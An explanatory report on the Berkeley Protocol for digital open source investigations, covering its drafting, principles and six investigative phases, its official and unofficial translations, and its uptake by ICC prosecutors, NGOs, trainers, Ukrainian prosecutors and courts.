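# The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations: adoption, translations and influence on courts

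## What is the Berkeley Protocol, and in which languages does it exist?

The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations is a guide to using public online material to investigate war crimes, other international crimes and human rights violations. It covers how to find, save, check and report on such material. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, School of Law led the drafting and published the Protocol in English with the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) in December 2020.

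Despite its name, the Protocol is guidance for practitioners, not a treaty. No state has signed it and no court has to apply it. The name follows two earlier UN manuals of the same kind, the Minnesota Protocol on investigating suspicious deaths and the Istanbul Protocol on documenting torture.

### Origins

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave crimes. In the early 2010s, human rights lawyers noticed that many of its cases were collapsing almost as soon as they began. Edward Lempinen, writing for UC Berkeley in early 2023, recounts that the Human Rights Center sent a doctoral student to The Hague to find out why. The student concluded that too much of the evidence came second-hand, from reports by respected organisations, and that survivors' accounts often lacked firm corroboration.

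The Syrian government's attempt to crush an uprising then left an enormous quantity of footage online. This footage could corroborate witnesses, but investigators had no common standard for handling it. This is the university's account of its own project, and it probably makes the protocol's development look more direct than it was. In the foreword to OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Eric Stover of the Human Rights Center start the story earlier, with a 2009 meeting of lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists at Berkeley.

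Stover coordinated the drafting with two colleagues from the Center, Alexa Koenig and Lindsay Freeman. They held workshops in Bellagio, Essex and The Hague between 2017 and 2019, and the project included more than 150 consultations with experts. Five of the twelve members of the editorial committee worked or had worked in the prosecutors' offices of international courts. They included Richard Goldstone, a former chief prosecutor of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, and Michel de Smedt, who ran investigations for the ICC prosecutor. OHCHR staff also contributed, but the office does not name its employees in its publications.

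### Scope and principles

The Berkeley Protocol covers digital open source information, which is material on the internet that any member of the public can obtain by looking at it, buying it or requesting it from a public body under a freedom of information law. This includes material on sites that require a login, as long as anyone may register. It also includes hacked or leaked files that somebody has put online, though law or ethics may restrict their use. The Protocol does not cover writing to other internet users to ask for information.

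The drafters also recommend no particular software or platform, since these change too fast. Instead, they set out fourteen principles, of which five are professional (accountability, competency, objectivity, legality and security awareness), four concern method (accuracy, data minimisation, preservation and security by design) and five are ethical (dignity, humility, inclusivity, independence and transparency). In practice, accountability means keeping records good enough to explain one's method in the witness box. In *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a post that appeared three weeks after the release, Matthew Renshaw and Lauren Chaplin (2020) of the law firm Leigh Day described only the five professional principles as the Protocol's core.

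Some of these principles conflict. Data minimisation means collecting only what a stated purpose requires, which favours selecting items by hand over downloading in bulk. Collecting too much creates privacy risks and storage costs, and leaves lawyers with more files to disclose if the case comes to trial. But preservation requires investigators to collect enough, because online posts can disappear. Investigators may also hide their identity online for their own safety, but transparency forbids them from gaining access to a closed group under false pretences. OHCHR gives no formula for resolving these conflicts and expects investigators to adapt the methods to their own mandate and resources.

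### One video, six phases

The Protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. An invented case shows what each involves. Ana, an investigator at a small NGO, is looking into attacks on hospitals. At 18:20 on 14 March, somebody posts a 47-second video to a public channel on the messaging app Telegram. According to the caption, a jet has just bombed the hospital in the town of Velna. The video shows smoke rising behind a water tower and a bell tower, and its soundtrack includes a roar.

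In online inquiry, the search stage, Ana tries the town's name in every local language and spelling. She uses several search engines and browsers because her location, device and search history all affect the results. She also keeps several explanations in mind. A jet may have bombed the hospital, but a shell may have hit it instead, a fuel store next door may have blown up, or the clip may come from a different war.

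After finding the post, she makes a preliminary assessment, a quick judgement about whether the video is worth saving. The video is relevant to her subject, and nothing about it looks obviously wrong. It may also disappear soon, since platforms remove violent footage under their own rules and users delete their posts. She decides to save the video, the caption and the comments, but not the channel's thousands of other posts.

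The fourth annex in every edition is a collection form. In the Arabic edition, OHCHR's *بروتوكول بيركلي بشأن التحقيقات الرقمية المفتوحة المصدر* (2023), the form has spaces for the collector's name and internet address, the start and finish times of the collection, the web address of the post, the page's source code, a screenshot, the software and the hash values.

A hash value is a short code that a program computes from the whole content of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is 64 characters long. If anyone later cuts a single frame from Ana's video, the program will return a completely different code. A matching hash therefore shows that the file in the courtroom is, bit for bit, the file that Ana saved at 19:05 on 14 March. It doesn't show what happened to the file before then, so a staged, mislabelled or AI-made video can also have a matching hash. A mismatch doesn't always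 mean tampering. If a colleague downloads the same clip from another channel that has compressed it again, the two hashes will differ even though the videos look identical to a viewer.

In the preservation phase, Ana puts the file in storage where nobody can overwrite it and works on a copy. She also keeps a chain of custody record, which is a log of who held the file, when, and what they did to it. For example, Ana downloads the video at 19:05 and moves it to the archive at 19:30. On 2 June her colleague Tom copies it to an encrypted drive for a prosecutor, whose office signs for the drive the next day and computes the hash again. A defence lawyer who suspects that someone switched the file can use the log to see whom to question. But the log starts with Ana, so it doesn't cover what happened between the phone that filmed the smoke and the Telegram channel. Asking the person who posted the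 video would go beyond open source work.

During verification, she tests the caption. She checks who runs the channel and whether it has posted false material before. She runs still frames through a reverse image search to find any older copies of the footage. Then she geolocates the video, which means working out where it was filmed by matching what is visible in it to maps or satellite pictures. The water tower and the bell tower line up as they do in the video from only one rooftop in Velna, and from there the smoke lies in the direction of the hospital. The location doesn't establish the date, so she compares a satellite picture from 13 March, which shows the hospital roof intact, with one from 15 March, which shows a hole in it. The shadows in the video fit late afternoon.

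In the last phase, investigative analysis, Ana compares the video with the other material she has, which includes other clips, photographs of the crater and statements by both armies. Bachelet and Stover distinguish in their foreword between crime-based evidence, which concerns what happened, and linkage evidence, which ties a person to it. Ana's video is useful as crime-based evidence but nearly useless as linkage evidence. It never shows an aircraft, so she has to record that gap and may well go back to searching.

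### The same video in court

Suppose that years later a prosecutor offers the video as evidence against an air force commander. She has to authenticate it by showing that it is what she says it is, a recording of the attack on Velna's hospital on 14 March. The hash and the custody record help show that the file wasn't altered between Ana's computer and the courtroom. The geolocation and the satellite pictures connect the footage to the place and the day. She needs both kinds of evidence, since even a perfectly preserved video may show the wrong town.

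Admissibility is whether the judges may consider the video at all. Rules differ between courts, but OHCHR notes that lawyers must typically be able to establish authenticity and chain of custody, and that judges could exclude an item because of a breach of someone's privacy. Weight is how much the video counts once the judges consider it. They could accept that it is genuine and rely on it for the time and place of the explosion, but give it almost no weight on whose aircraft was responsible.

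The Protocol's drafters wrote only that handling material properly makes it more likely that lawyers can use it. Renshaw and Chaplin went too far in suggesting that potentially all photos and videos are admissible if investigators follow the Protocol. Judges apply the rules of their own court, and a video that shows very little remains weak evidence however carefully it is archived.

### Publication dates and official editions

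The Berkeley Protocol was launched online on 1 December 2020. The International Nuremberg Principles Academy, a foundation devoted to international criminal law, organised the event with five partners and recorded it in its *Nuremberg at 75* (2020). The event also commemorated the first use of film as evidence in an international trial. The text released that month was in English and had "advance version" on its cover.

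Lempinen wrote in early 2023 that the formal launch was still to come later that year, which conflicts with the rest of the record. He may have meant an event for the finished UN edition, but the drafters give the launch year as 2020 in the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center's *Call for Feedback*, an undated questionnaire for users.

Renshaw and Chaplin were plainly mistaken when they wrote on 22 December 2020 that the Protocol was already out in all six UN languages. In the foreword to the same text, Bachelet and Stover wrote that the translations were still to come. The UN library's record for OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022) is also confusing. Its summary lists editions in all six languages as forthcoming, but the record links to the finished files in all six. Presumably a cataloguer copied an early description and nobody updated it.

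Printer's notes date the Arabic edition and the Russian one, OHCHR's *Протокол Беркли по ведению расследований с использованием открытых цифровых данных* (2022), to the month. Other dates come from the UN iLibrary, the UN's online publishing platform, which lists the book chapter by chapter. Its entries include OHCHR's *Investigation Process* (2022) for the final English text, OHCHR's *Авторы и участники* (2023) for the Russian, OHCHR's *Proceso de investigación* (2024) for the Spanish and OHCHR's *数据格局评估模板* (2024) for the Chinese.

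| Edition | Copyright year | Release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, advance version | 2020 | launch on 1 December 2020 |
| English, final (HR/PUB/20/2) | 2022 | iLibrary, June 2022 |
| Russian | 2022 | print, December 2022; iLibrary, August 2023 |
| Arabic | 2023 | print, May 2023 |
| Spanish | 2023 | iLibrary, March 2024 |
| Chinese | 2023 | iLibrary, April 2024 |
| French | not in the library record | file in the UN library, no separate date |

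The iLibrary dates are later than the printing dates. The Russian edition reached the platform eight months after it was printed, so Spanish and Chinese readers may have had their editions in 2023. Even on the earliest plausible dates, readers waited about two years for an official version in a language other than English.

### Unofficial translations

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainians translated the Protocol and published it. Freeman told Lempinen that they did so on their own initiative, and the Human Rights Center then posted their translation on its website. If they began as promptly as she describes, they must have worked from the advance version, because the final English edition was still some months away. The UN's promised translations did not include Ukrainian because it is not an official UN language.

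In June 2026 the Iran Human Rights Documentation Center, an NGO, released its own Persian translation, *پروتکل برکلی در مورد تحقیقات متن باز دیجیتال* (2026), which follows the 2022 edition. A notice on the first page says that the UN has not approved the text, that it is for study and research, and that anyone who needs the Protocol for legal or administrative purposes should use the original or an official translation.

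The caution is reasonable, as the title shows. The translators rendered "open source" as *matn-baz*, literally "open text", which is the usual Persian term for open-source software. The Protocol has a paragraph distinguishing such software from open source information. A reader who continues past the title will soon understand what is meant, but people arguing in court over what the Protocol recommends would want to have the English text as well.

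A translation lets more people work from the Protocol, such as a police officer in Kharkiv or a volunteer archivist who reads Persian but no English. It can also give them a shared vocabulary. Freeman said that in Ukraine the Protocol's terms were already helping police, NGOs and foreign lawyers understand each other. But the availability of a translation is not evidence that anyone has read it, let alone filled in the form in the fourth annex. The drafters do not claim to know how widely the Protocol is used. The UC Berkeley Human Rights Center and its partner InterJust, working with OHCHR, ask in a questionnaire who is applying the Protocol, how they apply it and where it falls short.

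## Who uses the Protocol, and what do they do with it?

An organisation can cite the Protocol, train people from it, write it into its own procedures, or show that it handled a particular item as the Protocol recommends. The table applies these four degrees of use to Ana, the fictional investigator who saved a video of a bombed hospital in Velna.

| Degree of use | What Ana's NGO does | What an outsider would need to see |
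| --- | --- | --- |
| Citing | names the Protocol in a report on attacks on hospitals | the report |
| Training | sends Ana on a course that teaches it | the course materials |
| Writing it into procedures | makes staff fill in the collection form for every download | the NGO's manual |
| Showing it for one item | hands over the form, hash value and custody log for the Velna video | those records |

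An NGO may cite the Protocol in every funding application and still keep its videos in an unlabelled folder. An archivist who has never heard of the Protocol may hash every file and log every copy, since both practices predate its publication in 2020. Outsiders mostly see citations rather than working practices, because many manuals are internal and custody logs usually stay in case files until a trial.

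### The ICC prosecutor

The Office of the Prosecutor (OTP) investigates and brings cases at the ICC and is separate from the court's judges. In September 2022 it issued guidelines for civil society organisations, *Documenting international crimes and human rights violations for accountability purposes*, with Eurojust, the EU agency through which national prosecutors cooperate, and the EU's network of war crimes prosecutors. The Protocol appears in a "See also" footnote to the chapter on online investigations and in a list of twenty resources at the back. The three bodies note that they do not necessarily share all the views in the listed works. They cited the 2020 advance version, although the final English edition was already out, and the footnote shortens and misspells the title as "Berkley Protocol".

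The OTP cited the Protocol guardedly, and it could not have used the guidelines to adopt the Protocol for its own staff. The three bodies wrote the guidelines for NGOs and stated that they had not designed them for prosecutors. They described them as a set of dos and don'ts, not a manual, and NGOs do not have to follow them either.

But the chapter is much closer to the Protocol than the footnote suggests. It advises NGOs to record most of the information on the Protocol's collection form. The minimum is the web address, the source code and a dated screenshot, and the chapter also lists details such as the uploader's identity and the comments. Ana would produce nearly the same record for her video whichever text she followed.

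The guidelines may resemble the Protocol because they drew on it, or because both texts reflect working habits at the OTP, whose head of investigations sat on the Protocol's editorial committee. In places the guidelines are more specific than the Protocol's general principles. For example, they recommend synchronising the computer's clock with a time server so that nobody can dispute when a download took place. They are also less carefully worded, and twice use "hashtag" instead of "hash value".

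Other ICC staff contributed to the Protocol. Lempinen mentions workshops on open source evidence that the Human Rights Center was holding with the ICC and others around 2014. This involvement probably helps explain why the text suits prosecutors so well, but it didn't commit the court to anything.

The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) covers international crimes that people commit or assist by means of computers. Its section on gaining access to evidence is another place where the OTP could have mentioned the Protocol but did not. In that section, the OTP undertakes to seek early preservation of data that might disappear, and reports that it has upgraded its systems for storing and reviewing large volumes of material. The policy does refer repeatedly to an unofficial text, the Tallinn Manual, in which independent experts set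 out how international law applies to cyber operations. Still, the policy mainly concerns which acts count as crimes, so the omission is weak evidence about how OTP investigators save social media posts.

Derechos Digitales and EFF's *Joint Comments on the Draft Policy on Cyber Enabled Crimes* (2025) urged the OTP to advance guidelines for collecting, preserving and securing digital evidence, but did not mention the Protocol, four and a half years after its release. The two digital rights groups may not have known about it, or they may have wanted rules that the OTP itself would endorse.

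The OTP published the final policy on 3 December 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the OTP acknowledged the particular difficulties of collecting, authenticating and preserving digital evidence and promised to strengthen its technical capacity. Wilmshurst (2026), in a paper for the think tank Chatham House, notes that the OTP also plans to explore whether clear guidelines for data preservation requests are desirable. The paper's discussion of open source material covers manipulation, authentication and corroboration but does not mention the Protocol. A footnote lists Berkeley alongside Bellingcat as an organisation that investigates crimes.

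Outsiders can be confident only that the OTP has cited the Protocol, which isn't the same as formally adopting it. The OTP may well have also written parts of the Protocol into unpublished instructions.

### UN investigative bodies

UN investigative bodies have separate mandates and set their own methods, so OHCHR's name on the Protocol's cover does not mean that every UN investigation follows it. On 4 March 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted to establish a commission of inquiry on Ukraine (Just Security, *Ukraine May Mark a Turning Point in Documenting War Crimes*, 2022). A commission of this kind publishes reports on what happened and typically needs only reasonable grounds to believe its findings. The UN's mechanisms for Syria and Myanmar instead collect and store evidence and prepare files for prosecutors, who will have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

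Following the Protocol would therefore involve different work for the commission and for a mechanism. The commission might use Ana's video to support one paragraph about attacks on hospitals, and would spend most of its effort on verification. A mechanism might keep the same video for fifteen years before any court asked for it. By then the mechanism might be unable to find Ana, so the hash value and the custody log would matter as much as the geolocation.

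A commission cites the Protocol when it names it in a report, and writes it into its procedures when its published methodology requires staff to record the details on the collection form. Neither shows how staff handled a particular video, and UN bodies usually keep those records confidential to protect their sources. OHCHR's role in publishing the Protocol is not evidence that a commission has cited it, written it into its procedures or followed it in practice.

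### NGOs and archives

Some NGOs have published their procedures, so outsiders can examine these as well as citations of the Protocol. The Global Legal Action Network (GLAN) is an organisation of lawyers that brings human rights cases, and Bellingcat is a group of researchers who use online material to investigate conflicts and crimes. In a joint manual, GLAN and Bellingcat (2022) describe their methodology as a set of standard operating procedures. They caution against treating it as an alternative to the Protocol, which they regard as high-level guidance.

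Under the principle of preservation, for instance, Ana should save the video before it disappears. A standard operating procedure would specify which program to open, what to call the file and where to log it. GLAN and Bellingcat worked out these steps partly by simulating, as realistically as they could, a legal challenge in an English court, then revising the draft to address the problems they found. In 2022 they finished the manual and set up a Justice and Accountability Unit that uses it to investigate events in Ukraine.

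This is good evidence of written procedures that are meant to work alongside the Protocol. It is weaker evidence of the Protocol's influence, because the exercise would have exposed many of the same problems if the Protocol had never existed. A manual is also not proof that investigators followed every step.

Mnemonic, an organisation that archives evidence of human rights abuses in Syria, Sudan and Yemen, has a looser connection with the Protocol. A few weeks into the invasion of Ukraine, its director, Hadi Al Khatib, told Just Security that verification procedures in the field had improved, and he singled out the Protocol as a key development. He said Mnemonic had been able to offer archiving infrastructure to groups working on Ukraine almost immediately, which he credited to years of experience. He also spoke of ten years of work on Syria, most of which came before the Protocol, so archivists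 were presumably already doing some of what the drafters recommended.

The archivists had learned from platform takedowns that they needed to save material quickly. Derechos Digitales and EFF report that when YouTube tightened its automatic filter against extremism in 2017 and 2018, it removed more than 206,000 videos of the Syrian conflict. These included at least 381 clips of air strikes on hospitals that independent researchers had already authenticated. Archives that had saved only links to those clips, rather than copies, could no longer show them to a court. Archivists can use the Protocol to decide what to save, but they still need access to the material. Al Khatib complained that Twitter gave academic institutions an ability to archive posts that it denied to human rights groups.

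Other NGOs need rules for work on the ground, which the Protocol leaves out. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian team that has investigated war crimes since 2014, issued a manual called *War Crimes* (2023) with the civil society platform CivilM+. It has chapters on photographing damage and on securing a site after shelling.

### Training

The Human Rights Center publishes guidance and also trains people. Its partners include the International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ), an NGO that works on how societies deal with past abuses. ICTJ's *A New Digital Approach to Human Rights Documentation and Advocacy* (2024) describes an introductory course on open source investigation for Yemeni and Libyan activists in 2023, followed by advanced courses a year later. Sixteen people from Yemeni NGOs and victims' groups attended one of the advanced courses.

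Participants in the first advanced course worked in groups on a case study, from planning through assessment to verification, and presented their findings on the last day. A further course trained participants, most of them Libyan, to teach the subject themselves. They had to design a lesson and write a commentary on a submission in South Africa's case against Israel at the International Court of Justice. The research group Forensic Architecture had used open digital sources for that submission.

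ICTJ does not mention the Protocol in its account. The courses probably taught much of its content, because the stages of the exercise match several of the Protocol's phases and staff from the centre that drafted it helped run the courses. There is also little evidence of results. One Libyan participant said the course had improved his or her ability to verify information, which is encouraging but does not show that the training led to an archive of properly recorded videos. Brian Nguyen, who manages training at the Human Rights Center, said the work could become a model for other regions if it proved successful.

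Another reason Nguyen gave for training local people is that investigators who have the skills themselves depend less on Western governments and organisations. Local investigators also know the languages. In Ana's case, someone who grew up near Velna might recognise the bell tower at once and tell from an accent in the video that the caption was wrong.

### Journalists

Journalists use the same footage but have different aims. Suppose a newspaper reporter finds the Velna video on the same evening as Ana. The reporter has a few hours to decide whether it is genuine. She can publish once she has matched the two towers to a map and searched for older copies, with a sentence on what she still doesn't know. If she is wrong, the newspaper prints a correction.

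A prosecutor may use the video ten years later to help convict a particular commander. She has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and she must tell the defence about material that suggests the commander is not guilty. She therefore needs the original file, the custody log and ideally a witness who can explain both. The reporter may have promised her source anonymity, but the judges may want to know exactly who supplied the file.

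Much of the Protocol's advice on searching and verification is useful to both. The custody log is mainly extra work for the reporter unless a prosecutor asks for her material, which has become quite likely in Ukraine. More than a dozen national prosecutors have set up units to gather evidence on the war, according to Justice Info's *Insights on the digital revolution for war crimes probes in Ukraine*, and citizens and expert NGOs are pushing them to consider open source material.

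Bellingcat does both journalistic and legal investigations. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, told Just Security that the difficulty with newcomers was organising them so that their output was useful to investigators in either field. He advised archiving from the first day, before platforms or users could delete anything. A reporter who does only this and computes a hash value for each file will have saved much of what a prosecutor would later need, and it will take her little time.

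### Ukraine

Ukrainians were documenting war crimes long before the Protocol existed. Oleksandra Matviychuk, who heads the Center for Civil Liberties in Kyiv, was among the first to organise this work in Crimea and eastern Ukraine. She told Just Security that her group had coordinated thousands of volunteers after the Euromaidan, the pro-democracy protests of late 2013 and early 2014. In August 2021, the Human Rights Center began working on an investigation related to Ukraine and consulting Ukrainian NGOs about Russian cyberattacks. The Protocol's drafters therefore already had contacts in the country when Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022.

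Thirteen days later, on 9 March, Ukraine's Prosecutor General, Iryna Venediktova, wrote on Twitter that a team of her prosecutors was registering evidence of war crimes from open sources. She wrote that they were doing this in line with Ukraine's Criminal Procedure Code and the Protocol, "so that such evidence is admissible before international judicial institutions". Lempinen reproduces the post.

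Venediktova's statement carries more weight than a polite reference because, as the country's chief prosecutor, she was describing what her own staff did. It is also independent of the Protocol's drafters. But she made it in a Twitter post, not an office instruction, and gave no example of an item and its records. She was also too optimistic about admissibility, as Renshaw and Chaplin had been. She did mention the Criminal Procedure Code, and her prosecutors had to obey Ukrainian law whatever they thought of the Protocol.

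Later in the first year, Ukrainians made their own translation of the Protocol, and Human Rights Center staff gave online training to NGOs in the Ukraine 5 AM Coalition, named for the hour the invasion began. Lindsay Freeman, one of the Protocol's drafters, told Lempinen that even the police had begun to use it. She did not say which police units, or whether officers were filling in the collection form or only reading the text.

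The shared vocabulary that Freeman described, which she said the ICC was also starting to use, could prevent serious misunderstandings. If an NGO tells a police officer that it has "verified" a video, it may mean only that somebody has found the street on a map, while the officer may think that it has also checked the date and the person who posted it. This confusion is less likely to reach court if both use the word as the Protocol does. However, Lempinen quotes no Ukrainian police officer or NGO worker who noticed the change.

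Most of Lempinen's account comes from the Protocol's drafters. Just Security is a useful check because its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people from a range of organisations. They too found the Protocol in use. Freeman was helping Ukrainian groups adapt it to the war and standardise their work. But the reporters also found many more problems than Lempinen describes. Experienced staff had left NGOs to join the army, and the organisations were training new volunteers in a hurry. Freeman herself said that many groups claimed to be collecting evidence for legal cases but had no lawyers, and that they did not necessarily follow the strict procedures that criminal courts require to protect the defence.

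There was also no single place to send evidence. The ICC had one online portal, Ukraine's Prosecutor General had another, the president's office had announced a third, and the culture ministry had a fourth for damage to cultural heritage. Somebody who uploaded the same video to all four would create four records, perhaps under different rules, and a defence lawyer could ask why they differed. Kateryna Busol, a Ukrainian lawyer, expected the institutions to merge their portals or at least explain how they worked. Rebecca Hamilton, a law professor and former member of the ICC's prosecution division, was more worried, seeing a massive over-collection of material with no system to coordinate its use. The Protocol's principle of data minimisation is meant to prevent over-collection, so many collectors either had not read it or had not found it persuasive during the invasion.

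Some investigators searched online to find people to interview rather than to collect evidence for court. Dmytro Koval, who works with Truth Hounds, explained that investigators could no longer reach many of the places where attacks had happened. They looked for leads in open source material, then tried to interview victims and witnesses. An investigator who uses Ana's video only to find the hospital's night nurse needs a perfect custody log less, because the nurse's account will be the evidence. The investigator should still save the video properly in case the nurse refuses to testify.

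Steve Kostas, a lawyer at the Open Society Justice Initiative, saw real progress since the war in Syria. Groups in Ukraine were already asking which unit had fired and from what direction, questions that investigators in Syria had not asked until years after the events. The answers provide the linkage evidence that Ana's video lacks. But he attributed the change to what the whole field had learned, and he warned that few legal proceedings had yet tested the Protocol or the methods people were using.

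Lempinen and Just Security published their accounts within a year of the invasion, so those accounts don't show whether the police or the 5 AM Coalition kept up the practice into 2025 and 2026. Prosecutors did continue to cooperate. Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine formed a joint investigation team in the first weeks of the war, and in March 2025 the ICC Office of the Prosecutor said it was participating in a joint team on Ukraine under Eurojust. Prosecutors who exchange files across borders have good reason to want the same information with every video. We will learn whether Venediktova's team recorded that information for each item mainly when prosecutors offer the videos in court and defence lawyers ask to see the logs.

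## Has the Protocol changed how courts treat online evidence?

Published rulings show only a slight effect. Ukraine's Supreme Court named the Protocol in a ruling of 30 January 2025, but it also relied on the country's Criminal Procedure Code and would probably have reached the same result without the Protocol. The ICC has developed its own approach to videos and social media. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) reviews that approach and reports no ICC ruling that cites the Protocol.

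Suppose judges accept Ana's video of the hospital in Velna. If they write that she followed the Protocol, they at least know the text. If they do not mention the Protocol but rely on her collection form, hash value and custody log, the Protocol has influenced the evidence, though perhaps not the judges. Or they may simply ask who filmed the video, whether the place fits and whether a witness confirms it. These questions may resemble the Protocol's, but they are not a sign of its influence, because judges asked such questions about photographs long before 2020.

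### How the ICC admits evidence

Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, allows judges to rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence, considering its probative value and whether admitting it would prejudice the fairness of the trial. It has no special rule for online material. Ana's video is relevant because it helps to show that the hospital was attacked. Its probative value is how far it can prove the attack, which depends on whether it is reliable and how much it shows. Admitting it could cause prejudice if, for example, the defence could not test where it came from. Judges exclude an item when the prejudice is out of proportion to the probative value.

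In earlier trials, judges often applied this test when a lawyer offered the item. Minogue, Allen and colleagues explain in *Putting Principles into Practice* that the lawyer had to give reasonable grounds for believing the item was authentic. For a video, this meant evidence that it was original and unaltered, and of its date or location. A file like Ana's would have helped at that point.

More recently, ICC judges have let the parties submit their evidence throughout the trial and have considered admissibility and weight together in the final judgment. This saves time but produces few rulings on individual items. In the trial of Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, two militia leaders from the Central African Republic, the judges recognised 19,590 items of documentary evidence as formally submitted, according to slides from the Galway ICC Summer School (2026). That is too many to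 discuss individually in a judgment. The lack of ICC rulings on the Protocol is therefore weaker evidence against its influence than it seems, since a well-kept custody log may have reassured judges even if they never mentioned it.

### ICC rulings before and after the Protocol

ICC judges relied on online videos before the Protocol existed. On 15 August 2017 they issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, drawing extensively on videos that appeared to show his part in executions. In a second warrant in July 2018, they noted an expert report that had found no trace of forgery or manipulation in a video. But judges need only reasonable grounds to issue a warrant, and Al-Werfalli died before he could appear in court, so no defence lawyer challenged the videos at a trial.

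The defence did challenge videos in the case of Al Hassan, whom the ICC tried for crimes in Timbuktu, Mali. It disputed the authenticity and integrity of several that nobody had formally authenticated. In their 2024 judgment, the judges found them reliable for four reasons:

1. A witness identified the places where some of the videos had been filmed.
2. A geolocation expert identified the same likely places.
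3. Another expert examined the metadata, the information stored with a file about its history, and established when the files had been modified.
4. Other videos, which had been authenticated, showed similar scenes.

Most of the judges' reasoning in *Al Hassan* resembles the Protocol's verification phase, but they could easily have reasoned the same way without it. Opinio Juris' *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* (2025) places their approach in a line of cases on corroboration that includes the Yugoslavia tribunal's treatment of intercepted conversations in *Krstić* (2001). The judges' reasoning on the contested videos is also very brief and appears in footnote 3,458 of the judgment.

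Yekatom and Ngaïssona was one of two judgments in 2025 that dealt with material from Facebook. The judges held that they could not attribute messages to an account's owner without further proof that the owner had sent them. They also held that an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, was not enough to prove where somebody was. The Protocol does not cover private messages, but investigators who work with public posts face the same problem. If a boast about bombing a hospital appears on a commander's account, they still need evidence that the commander wrote it.

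In Abd-Al-Rahman, a case about crimes in Darfur, the judges declined to rely on a Facebook expert because lawyers had questioned him about material they had not properly introduced. An online investigator could not have prevented that.

### Interviews with ICC judges

McDermott and her co-authors interviewed 12 ICC judges between October 2022 and March 2025 to learn what the judgments leave out. Eleven were sitting judges, on a court that normally has 18, and one had recently retired. The researchers promised anonymity, and two of them coded every transcript independently before comparing results. They asked about user-generated evidence, which ordinary people record on personal devices and do not necessarily post online. Six judges said they didn't know the term or that the court did not use it.

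The judges expected the parties to do most of the testing of this evidence. Judge 12 saw no reason to prove the authenticity of each item "with a very technical protocol" if the other side did not dispute it. The judge was speaking generally, and the answers that McDermott and colleagues quote mention no other protocol of any kind. Judge 9 thought that the party relying on an item must prove that it is real and support it with testimony in court. The prosecutor would therefore need Ana's custody log from the start under Judge 9's approach, but might never need it at trial under Judge 12's.

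Judge 9 knew about geolocation and suggested that the investigator who did the geolocating could testify. Almost all the judges wanted to know the source of a recording. Judge 11 thought it "dangerous" to rely on a single item as direct evidence, and Judge 7 did not expect any case to rest entirely on such material.

Nine of the 12 judges had heard of deepfakes (AI-generated images, audio or video). Two of the other three first learned of them from the researchers' consent form and information sheet. The judges did not expect lawyers to get real footage excluded merely by saying it might be fake. Judge 7 wanted a reasonable basis for such an allegation. Four judges said explicitly that they would have to exclude an actual deepfake, although the ICC has no specific rule requiring this.

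Only one of the 12 judges proposed new admissibility rules. The others thought the existing rules were flexible enough, which leaves little room for the court to write the Protocol into its law. The Protocol could still affect how the parties prepare evidence. The study is good evidence of judges' attitudes but weaker evidence of what they do with a disputed video, because they answered general questions without a case file.

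Training may have given the Protocol some indirect influence. In *Using mobile phone footage as evidence in human rights investigations*, the British research funder UKRI reports that a Swansea University project drew on the Protocol's principles when it developed guidance for lawyers and judges. ICC judge Solomy Balungi Bossa says in the same piece that the project's research informed her and her colleagues. However, UKRI funded the project and was describing its success, and Bossa does not name a ruling that the research changed.

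### Ukraine's courts

Ukraine's Criminal Procedure Code has no special rules for open source evidence, which Ukrainian lawyers usually call OSINT (open source intelligence). An investigator or prosecutor inspects a website or Telegram channel under article 237 and writes a record, with screenshots and downloaded files attached. Under article 86, evidence is admissible if the authorities obtained it as the Code requires. The Prosecutor General's Office directed prosecutors to the Protocol in a letter of 28 August 2021, so the Protocol may have shaped some of these records even where judges do not mention it.

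*Оцінка результатів OSINT у судовій практиці* ("Assessment of OSINT results in judicial practice") (Hloviuk, 2025) discusses five rulings by the Supreme Court's criminal division.

| Date of ruling | Online material | Outcome | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 September 2022 | pages on VKontakte, a Russian social network, and Instagram | excluded | the prosecutor inspected them while the investigation was suspended |
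| 12 November 2024 | social media pages and Myrotvorets, a site that lists alleged enemies of Ukraine | accepted | the investigator complied with article 237 |
| 30 January 2025 | online news reports | accepted | the record complied with the Code and fitted the other evidence; the judges also cited the Protocol |
| 15 May 2025 | a Telegram channel | excluded | the prosecutor inspected it during the trial without the court's instruction |
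| 21 July 2025 | websites and Telegram channels | accepted | the inspections complied with article 237 and the defence offered nothing to refute them |

In the January 2025 case, an investigator from the Security Service's Kherson office had inspected the reports with technical specialists and archived them. The defence argued that information from the internet was unreliable, but the judges accepted the archived reports as evidence. They said that archiving protects material over time, including its authenticity, availability and understandability, and that this matched the standards in the Berkeley Protocol, which they called the "Berkeley Protocols".

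This is the best evidence that the Protocol has influenced a court, but it is modest. The judges also noted that the reports did not contradict the other evidence, that an authorised official had drawn up the record as the Code required, and that the defence had pointed to no sign of falsification. In the passage Hloviuk quotes, they do not mention a hash value or a custody log.

The Supreme Court's ruling of 15 May 2025 shows that the Protocol can do little when the authorities break domestic procedure, since even a perfect custody log would not have changed the result. On 20 February 2023 a witness told the trial court that he had seen a Telegram video of the accused taking an oath to join the police in occupied territory. Six days later the prosecutor inspected the channel and saved the video. The trial court relied on it to convict. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a prosecutor needs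 the court's instruction to carry out an investigative step during a trial.

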